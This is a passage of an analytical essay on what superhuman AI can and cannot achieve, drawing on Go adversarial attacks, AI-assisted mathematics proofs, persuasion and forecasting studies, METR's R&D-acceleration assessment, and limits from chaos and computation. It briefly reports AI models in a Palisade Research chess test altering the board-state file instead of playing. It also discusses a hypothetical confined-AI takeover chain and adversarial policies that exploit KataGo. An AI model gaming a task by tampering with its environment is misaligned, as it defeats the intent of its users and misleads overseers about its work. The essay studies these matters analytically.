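Leela beats people by finding mistakes that they reliably make, and a machine can lose in the same way. KataGo, a Go program, is much stronger than the best human professionals, yet Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that it has a serious weakness.

Researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and could use KataGo's own network to predict the replies. An early version won through a technicality in computer scoring, and many Go players dismissed it. A later version won without relying on the technicality. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as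 safe until it was too late to save it.

The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker. KataGo did better when it was allowed to search longer, but it still lost about 72 per cent of the games when it examined 10 million positions per move. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, then learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. The method also worked on other superhuman Go programs.

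Nobody is certain why the programs make this mistake. One suggestion is that their networks judge whether a stone is safe by passing information from neighbouring stones, which goes wrong when the stones form a ring. A human beginner who saw the ring would understand the danger at once.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions that contained such rings. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For each defence, they trained a new attacker:

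| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 91 per cent |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81 per cent |
| A different type of neural network | 78 per cent |

Most of the successful new attacks were further variations on the ring. KataGo has had more training since then, so its current networks may be harder to beat. Someone would have to train another attacker to find out, because a defence that stops an old attack can still fail against a new one.

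This is good evidence that a program can play very well on average and still make gross errors in unusual situations. A superintelligence wouldn't necessarily have a similar weakness, since KataGo can only play Go and can't investigate why it keeps losing in the same way. But anyone who infers from a machine's superb results that it has no exploitable gaps should explain why KataGo had them.

### How the world differs from a board

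Chess and Go have fixed rules, and both players can see the whole position. Real conflicts have neither feature, which could make intelligence either more or less valuable.

Greater ability may be less valuable outside games like Go. A Go program learns from millions of games that each end with a clear result, while a war or a financial crisis happens once, and people argue for decades about what caused it. Someone who can't see what the other side has is also more likely to lose through bad luck.

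Odds chess is an especially poor guide to problems that have no opponent. Leela overcomes the loss of a rook because people blunder when the position gets complicated, but curing cancer offers no opponent's mistakes to exploit. Leela's results are therefore evidence about whether a machine could outmanoeuvre people, but hardly any evidence about whether it could cure diseases or build a probe that reaches another galaxy.

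On the other hand, a chess player can't borrow extra pieces or use the opponent's. A person or machine that starts with little in the real world can earn money, make allies and deceive people. It can also look for actions that nobody thought to forbid. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research asked several AI models to win a game against a powerful chess program. Some of them altered the computer file recording the pieces' positions so that the other program was losing, instead of trying to play better chess.

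Supporters of the power claim can fairly say that any list of a superintelligence's options will leave out those nobody has thought of. This makes the results from games less reassuring. But it doesn't show how many such options exist, and people can use unlisted options too, such as switching off a chess program that is beating them.

In the attack on KataGo, a much weaker player won with a strategy that KataGo didn't anticipate. But the researchers could practise against a copy of KataGo, and the copy didn't learn from its defeats. People facing a superintelligence might have neither advantage.

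## What have machines that already outdo people shown?

KataGo plays Go better than any person, but that gives it no power outside the game. By late 2026, AI systems had also surpassed leading experts at some research mathematics, and perhaps at persuasion. None of these systems is a superintelligence, because each still falls short of people in other ways. But they provide a partial test of what happens when a machine surpasses people at something important.

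### Famous problems in mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time. A computer has checked the proof, but in late November Williams still wrote only that it "appears to have solved" the problem.

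On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with computer-checked proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so it is too early to say how many are correct.

According to Noahpinion, an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another rule of the same kind can always undo the first. A single rule that meets this condition but turns two different lists into the same one is enough to disprove it. Nobody had found such a rule before, but anyone who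 has one can check it with routine algebra.

The Riemann hypothesis is more famous than either. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

where $s$ is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum only works when the real part is greater than 1, but there is a standard way to extend the function to other values. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½.

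These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and if the hypothesis is true, the formula's estimate is off by at most about 2.2 × 10¹², or roughly one part in eight billion.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a related result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the hypothesis. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the work took six weeks. Alpöge steered an internal version of Claude towards a promising approach, and the model then made technical advances involving some mathematics beyond his command. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote in a note quoted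 in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Is the Riemann proof correct?

Press reports differ on whether mathematicians had finished checking the proof. Raj (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence is arriving* on 23 November that they were still scrutinising it, but the people best placed to check it had certified it as correct two days earlier.

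Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. It runs to 17 million lines and builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. In a joint statement, Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities describe four checks:

1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
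2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several separate programs, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of further checks. The Hong Kong site unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no hidden assumptions. According to a Russian report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some repeat checks were still running on 22 November, but the completed ones had found no errors. Few long proofs by human mathematicians have been checked this thoroughly. The proof also covers a generalised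 version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study questions such as how many primes end in 7.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, had told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The uncertainty about the prize is therefore about the rules and gives little reason to doubt the proof.

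James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, said that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge admits that he released it before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. As with any long calculation, a person could check every line and still not understand the argument. Checking one line a second without sleep would take about 197 days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft explanation, so people may come to understand the proof.

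It is unclear whether the proof needed better ideas than people have, or just far more work than people can do. At 200 lines a day, a person would need more than 230 years to write 17 million lines. But machine-written code can be much longer than necessary, so the number of lines doesn't show how long the underlying argument is. If the main difficulty was the amount of work, the proof is better evidence for speed superintelligence than for quality superintelligence.

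The proof has also changed very little outside mathematics, which shows that a great intellectual achievement can bring hardly any power. It confirms many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis, but International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that it has no immediate practical applications. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding an exception, so people could already rely on the hypothesis in practice.

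### Why mathematics suits machines

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof quickly. A system that succeeds at a difficult step once in a thousand attempts has a 99.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000, and the proof checker Lean can automatically identify any attempt that works. The same system would be almost useless if each attempt required a month-long experiment.

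The check also has to be strict. If a human referee replaced Lean and accepted 1 per cent of wrong proofs, a thousand attempts would leave about ten wrong proofs alongside the single correct one. This is why Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) credits Lean with letting researchers trust proofs that AI has written. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, says Lean is much pickier than human reviewers, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic Staffer Claims AI Solved Riemann Hypothesis*.

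Writing proofs in Lean used to be slow work for specialists, but AI can now do most of it. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), mathematicians used Lean in the Navier–Stokes papers to establish who proved a theorem first, before anyone had written a readable explanation. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

Automatic checking also helps with training, because a system can attempt millions of problems and learn from the correct answers, much as AlphaZero learned from winning and losing games. Few important questions outside mathematics and programming have answers that anyone can check so quickly. The success in mathematics shows that machines can go well beyond what people have managed, but it is therefore a poor guide to how soon they will do so in medicine or politics.

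### A prediction that people are already near the limit

Machines may also have done well at mathematics because people are not very good at it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines could get as far ahead of people as they have in chess on only a few practical tasks. On many others, they think, most of the remaining error could not be removed by any reasoning from the available information, so trained people would already be close to the best possible performance.

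They also argue that power matters more than intelligence. Like supporters of the cultural explanation, they attribute people's growing power to better knowledge and tools. They expect AI to add to those tools, and think AI's power will depend heavily on what people allow it to do. They therefore want to limit the power of AI systems rather than prevent people from building clever ones. This assumes that people could enforce those limits on a machine that was better than they are at getting around them.

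Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions about AI. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, particularly if those people worked in teams and used simple software. They also predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), suggests how they do it. It tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000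 people in Britain. The most persuasive models packed their replies with factual claims, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate.

Donations cost people money but aren't clearly against their self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in 2025, when they discounted an earlier experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily. So the new result doesn't strictly refute their prediction, but it does count against the reasoning behind it. Canvassers practise for a living, and if they had been near the limit of what persuasion can do, no machine could have been almost three times as effective.

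Tripling a low rate of persuasion can still leave it low. If canvassers persuaded 4 people in 100 and a machine persuaded 12, for example, 88 would still refuse, so the machine would be far from able to talk everyone into anything. But a canvasser can talk to only one household at a time, while a company could run a million copies of the machine at once. The machine's greatest advantage might therefore be how many people it could talk to at once, rather than what it said to them.

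The Metaculus Cup tests the other prediction. In this tournament, run on the forecasting website Metaculus, people and AI systems give probabilities for events over several months. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI system has since won a Metaculus Cup.

The scoring rewards entrants for giving the eventual outcome a higher probability than the others do. Suppose one forecaster puts an event at 80 per cent and everyone else says 60 per cent. If it happens, the first forecaster gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points, compared with the others. If it doesn't, the first forecaster loses about 69. Forecasts count for as long as they stand, so entrants benefit from answering every question early and updating often. A machine can do this every day, but most people don't have the time.

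Winning such a tournament shows that AI can compete with very good individual forecasters, but it doesn't meet the terms of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, for three reasons. The tournament covers more than the political events they specified. They thought teams would be the hardest opponents, and the average of many forecasts usually beats most of the individuals who contribute to it. And with only a few dozen questions, a narrow win could be luck. To refute the prediction, a machine would have to beat good teams by a clear margin over several tournaments.

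### In the laboratory

In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues asked AI models and expert virologists about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of the experts, even though the experts only answered questions in their own specialities. Such a model might make a beginner much more capable, but only if the beginner can act on its advice.

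In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted tasks that represented the steps of a standard virology method. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

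So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

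The trial does not support the idea that expert-level answers turn beginners into experts. Laboratory work requires some manual skill, and a beginner may not know what to ask. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and there seems to be no published trial of this kind with the much stronger models of 2026. The trial also tested machines only as advisers. A machine that controlled its own laboratory equipment might do much better or run into different problems.

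### More code, but how much more software?

Even in programming, which takes place entirely on computers, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity much more than it increased finished software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

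Some of the extra code may have gone into improving existing programs, which a count of releases would miss. But the lack of extra downloads suggests that people did not get much more software they wanted. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it.

People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced developers used AI on randomly selected tasks. They believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. In a later trial, some of the same developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less. Neither reduction is clearly different from zero. METR (2026) thinks the true benefit could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that AI helped most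 may have been missing from the later trial.

### How much has AI sped up its own development?

Faster progress would matter more for the extrapolation in AI research than in any other field, because better AI systems could help build still better ones. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

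METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause this. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain that share is. If the share is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without its help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

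Anthropic's gain as a company was much smaller than the gains its employees reported. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR considers these estimates very weak evidence, partly because staff answered quickly and partly because one person's productivity differs from a company's. Anthropic also reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

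METR's figure warrants caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The index covers easily verified tasks, at which AI is unusually good, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if one includes models that Anthropic has not released.

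However, METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, as the Associated Press reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

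A doubling is a large effect for a technology that researchers still use mainly as an assistant. It is stronger evidence for the power claim than the Riemann proof, because better AI systems can affect many other kinds of work. But METR measured how quickly models improve on tests, which is only indirectly related to what people achieve with them.

### Is intelligence still what is missing?

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, thinks machines now have enough intelligence to overtake people in every field. Raj quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Wang compares the Riemann proof to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 began to solve the hardest problems in an American school mathematics competition. Those problems were harder than most that engineers and office workers face, yet the models were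 not very useful at work. Over the next two years, developers gave the models more of the knowledge and tools they lacked, and the models became good at programming and at acting on their own.

Wang expects this to happen again at a higher level. He argues that AI research is less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, and that machines will therefore be intelligent enough to do all of it and to speed up biology, economics and weapons research.

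That inference treats intellectual difficulty as a single scale, but the order of difficulty differs between machines and people. As Noahpinion observes, AI began to take on mathematicians' work before truck drivers', and the United States has slightly more long-distance truck drivers than it did a decade ago. An idea in AI research may be much easier to come up with than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and still take weeks of computing to test. Wang can reply that testing ideas is the kind of gap he means, but then he needs a reason to expect it to close quickly.

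Noah Smith starts from similar facts but is struck more by how little has changed. He thinks superintelligence, in a looser sense than Bostrom's, is "certainly here", yet most people still travel to work and collect a salary as before. Employment has held up, and productivity growth is decent but not amazing. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, expects that anyone who talks to Anthropic's model Fable 5 for an hour and then to their ten smartest friends will find the model cleverer. He finds it strange that such a machine has turned out to be "incremental". He thinks this is because reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones. It therefore works very well in mathematics and programming, where the gaps are orderly and answers are easy to check, and much less well in most other areas. The writer Ruxandra Teslo puts more of the blame on government and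 other sources of friction.

Smith doesn't conclude that AI will achieve little. He uses the German company Zeiss to show that a lot of useful knowledge has never been written down. Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines that are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee could explain how to make one, because the method consists of countless small techniques spread across the workforce. Smith suggests that AI could learn from sensors and recordings of people at work, then propose improvements for them to try. The AI would have to handle a huge amount of data, but it wouldn't need to be much cleverer than a person.

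The Zeiss example also suggests that Wang's "domain-specific know-how" could take a long time to acquire. A model can read every published paper on optics, but the recordings Smith imagines won't exist until somebody installs the equipment and persuades employees to wear it.

Wang and Smith therefore agree about much of what is missing and differ mainly about how hard it will be to supply. The evidence so far is too recent to settle that question. At the start of December 2026, the Riemann proof was less than two weeks old, and Anthropic had still not released the models behind much of the acceleration that METR found. For comparison, electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories did not see large productivity gains until the 1920s, after their owners had rebuilt them around electric motors.

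Smith's observation is a fair objection to anyone who expected great intelligence to transform the world as soon as it appeared. It is a weaker objection to the power claim, which concerns a mind that exceeds people at nearly everything, including the practical work that people still have to do. Better evidence would come from fields where machines can't easily check their own answers. For example, if AI-designed drugs began to pass clinical trials several times as often, that would support Wang far more than a proof of another famous theorem would.

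## What could no amount of thinking achieve?

Developers may eventually give machines the practical knowledge and equipment they still lack, but some limits would remain however intelligent a machine became. In some systems, small errors grow until they ruin any forecast. Some problems can't be solved by any general method, or by any that is fast enough to use. Sometimes the available information doesn't contain the answer. People face the same limits, so a superintelligence could have all of them and still be far more capable than we are.

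### How chaos limits prediction

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that two almost identical starts soon lead to very different results. John D. Cook's *Lyapunov exponents* (2022) gives the basic rule. An initial error $\varepsilon$ grows to at most about $\varepsilon e^{\lambda t}$ after a time $t$, where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, $\Delta$. This happens at time

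$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

The Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Because the formula contains a logarithm, each millionfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurement extends the forecast by only ln(1,000,000), or about 14, Lyapunov times.

Schötz and Boers (2026) provide a check on this rule. Their method for forecasting a simulated chaotic system reduced the early error by a factor of about a billion compared with the previous best. The rule predicts that this would make forecasts last 21 Lyapunov times longer. They lasted 23 Lyapunov times longer, 36 instead of 13.

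Heninger (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, applies the same reasoning to pinball. He imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three discs, each two centimetres in radius and five centimetres from the others. Every bounce multiplies any error in the ball's path by at least five. An initial error of a tenth of a millimetre grows larger than a disc's radius after four bounces, and an error the width of an atom, a million times smaller, does so after 12. Heninger concludes that nobody could predict more than 12 bounces, however intelligent they were.

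He adds that quantum mechanics forbids greater precision than this, but that limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball, the uncertainty principle would allow a prediction of a little over 20 bounces, though vibrating atoms in the ball and discs would probably spoil it sooner. The correction hardly affects his argument, since over ten million times more precision adds only about ten bounces.

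The pinball calculation is part of a larger AI Impacts investigation. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider a mind with unlimited intelligence and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that chaos puts a low ceiling on some of its abilities, because extra intelligence helps less and less when success depends on predicting a chaotic system. The mind could often still predict averages, such as the typical rainfall in April, but in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

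### How far ahead could anyone forecast the weather?

The main example in Heninger and Johnson's essay is the weather. They say simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than historical averages for the same place. That is a reasonable description of ordinary forecasts, but most estimates of the true limit are longer. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites one study that put the limit at about 15 days outside the tropics if starting measurements were ten times better. Other studies found limits of 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Averages of many forecasts may stay useful for about 23 days.

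Vonich and Hakim claimed to have gone further using GraphCast, an AI model that, according to *GraphCast* (2022), can forecast the world's weather ten days ahead in under a minute. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the weather that followed, then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecast more accurate. The adjustments were about as small as ordinary measurement errors, yet they reduced the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. In 61 cases where they optimised the starting conditions for 32-day forecasts, the forecasts stayed useful for an average of 27.5 days.

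Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing how the weather turned out. Vonich and Hakim meant the experiment to show only that suitable starting conditions exist. But the adjustments might also have compensated for mistakes in GraphCast. When they gave the adjusted conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

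A follow-up experiment makes the 30-day claim look weaker. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast. Its error over ten days fell by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting conditions. So an excellent fit doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. Either adjustment may also have fitted chance features of the particular period studied. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their earlier result shows a longer limit. Two to three weeks therefore seems a better estimate than ten days, and a month remains unproven.

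Forecasts would lengthen only slowly as measurements improved. Small errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so by the formula a millionfold improvement would add about 20 days. Even that may be too optimistic. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that there seems to be a fixed horizon however small the initial uncertainty. This could happen because errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large weather systems. If the first improvement in measurement gained four days, and each later one gained half as much as the one before, the total would never reach eight.

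Forecasts also depend on accurate equations. NOAA's *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability* describes a simple chaotic system in which better starting data can extend the forecast indefinitely, but only if the equation is exactly right. A superintelligence might find much better equations for the atmosphere, but it would still need instruments to measure the atmosphere's current state.

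A slightly longer forecast can still be very valuable. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the bad weather over the English Channel, which German forecasters did not expect. The Allies landed in Normandy while several German commanders were away from their posts. Gains in power therefore don't have to shrink just because gains in days of warning do.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

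Heninger argues that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that lets you do consistently well. But he acknowledges that expert pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. A reviewer in the forum thread *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

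Repeated correction works far better than a precise start. Suppose a machine could nudge Heninger's ball after every bounce, placing it to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the machine would correct it again, and so it could keep the ball between the discs indefinitely. Without corrections, a launch a million times more precise fails after 12 bounces.

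Fast control can also make up for poor prediction. A commenter in the thread cites experimental fusion reactors, which hold hot, turbulent gas in place by constantly adjusting magnetic fields. A pendulum will even balance upside down without any prediction if its pivot vibrates quickly enough. A machine that could sense and act much faster than people might therefore have its greatest advantage in systems that nobody can forecast for long.

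But the machine has to be able to act on the system. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) says that controlling a chaotic system requires corrections of the same kind as the disturbances, made before the errors have grown too large. This is possible in a reactor surrounded by sensors and magnets, but would be much harder in the atmosphere. If a butterfly can cause a hurricane, a flap of wings somewhere else may be able to stop one, as the commenter suggests, but the same sensitivity makes it almost impossible to know which flap would do it.

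The commenter's better suggestion for hurricanes is to change tax and insurance rules so that fewer people build houses on the coast, rather than try to control the weather. This plan works whichever day the storm arrives. Many other human plans also work without predicting specific events. Doctors can't tell which child would catch measles, for example, so they vaccinate all of them.

The reply fails when someone acts once and relies on a particular distant result. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a confined AI making a remark that slightly changes a person's tone in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events that ends with tiny factories capable of killing everyone. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless, because the result would depend on some detail that the AI couldn't predict. A machine that could watch what happened and keep intervening wouldn't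 need to foresee the whole chain.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, since humans can't predict chaotic systems either and have still built cities and landed on the Moon. The post argues that the important question is how much predictable structure people have yet to exploit, and that there is no principled reason to assume little is left. That is fair, but chaos theory gives no reason to assume a lot is left either.

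### Could a machine predict a person?

AI Impacts found evidence of chaos in single neurons and small networks of them. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is chaotic until the animal meets a smell it knows, then settles into a regular rhythm. Researchers disagree about whether the normal electrical activity of the human brain as a whole is chaotic or just noisy. The evidence is clearer for epileptic seizures, where prediction errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

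AI Impacts concludes from this that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, at least where the activity is chaotic. A superintelligence therefore couldn't try out thousands of arguments on a simulated person and choose one certain to work on the real person. To control a brain completely, it would need to make precise changes inside the brain more than once a second.

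This argument depends on how closely behaviour follows the details of brain activity. Someone asked the same simple sum twice will give the same answer, even though their neurons won't fire in exactly the same way both times. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance and calls its own result complicated. It also suggests checking how well people have managed to brainwash one another, but had not done so when it published.

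A persuader usually needs only to improve the odds, and can watch how the other person reacts before trying again. The AI systems that raised more money than professional canvassers did so without simulating anyone's brain. Chaos is therefore a good reason to doubt that a machine could precisely control a chosen person for years, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could persuade many people.

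### Problems with no general solution

Even with perfect information, no computer program can always answer certain questions. The best-known example is whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case.

Suppose somebody had a program, Checker, that could always tell from a program's code whether that program would eventually stop or run forever. They could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Checker on Contrary's own code, then runs forever if Checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if Checker predicts that it will run forever. Checker would be wrong about Contrary either way, so no program can always make this prediction correctly.

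Mathematicians call a problem like this undecidable. Walsh points out that no growth in computing power can make such a problem decidable. If Checker existed, it could settle many famous questions. For example, a short program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. Knowing whether that program ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

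Turing's proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but it leaves open how many individual cases a clever mind could solve, so Goldbach's conjecture may still be within reach. Engineers can also avoid the problem by writing software in a restricted style that makes it easy to prove that a program stops. This doesn't help with software somebody else wrote, especially if they wanted to make it hard to analyse.

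### Searches that take too long

Other problems have a method that always works but takes far too long. Suppose a planner has to find the best combination of yes-or-no decisions and knows no better way than trying them all. Ten decisions have 1,024 combinations, and each extra decision doubles the number. The table shows how many decisions a machine could handle in a year of searching.

| Combinations tested each second | Largest number of decisions |
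|---|---|
| A billion | 54 |
| A thousand times more | 64 |
| A million times more | 74 |
| 10²⁴ times more | 134 |

A machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more decisions. The last row uses Davidson and colleagues' estimate of how much effective compute could grow on Earth, and treats all of that growth as extra speed. Even at that speed, the machine couldn't handle 135 decisions within the year.

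A better method could save far more time than a faster machine. But for many practical problems, including the salesman's shortest round trip, nobody knows a method that keeps the time needed from growing exponentially in the worst case. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. For some other problems, there is a proof that the time must grow exponentially, as it does for perfect play in versions of chess on larger and larger boards.

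However, a chess program doesn't need to play perfectly to beat every human, and the salesman doesn't need the very shortest route. Researchers have found a route through 1.9 million towns and cities around the world. They can't prove that it is the shortest, but they have proved that it is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest, so a better route would save the salesman very little.

Walsh accepts that AI often gets around difficult problems with approximate methods, but adds that some problems have no good approximation. In other cases an approximate answer is worthless. In encryption, for example, a key that is nearly right doesn't reveal the message. A common type of encryption uses a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, and one a thousand times faster would still need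 10¹⁶ years. A superintelligence would do better to look for a mistake in the software or trick somebody into revealing the key.

### When the information is missing

Irreducible error is the part of a prediction's error that no reasoning could remove, given the information available. Suppose a school's records describe 100 children in exactly the same way, and 60 later graduate. The best possible forecast from those records is a 60 per cent chance for each child. A cleverer forecaster with the same records could not pick out the 40 who won't graduate.

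If we measure error by squaring the difference between forecast and outcome, the average error has two parts:

$$E\big[(y - f(x))^2\big] = E\big[(y - m(x))^2\big] + E\big[(m(x) - f(x))^2\big]$$

$x$ is the available information, $y$ is the outcome, $f(x)$ is the forecast and $m(x)$ is the average outcome among all cases with the same information. The first term on the right is the irreducible error. The second comes from imperfect reasoning, and an ideal forecaster would reduce it to zero. If we count graduating as 1 and not graduating as 0, the irreducible error in the school example is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A forecaster who gave every child an 80 per cent chance would add 0.2², or 0.04, to that error.

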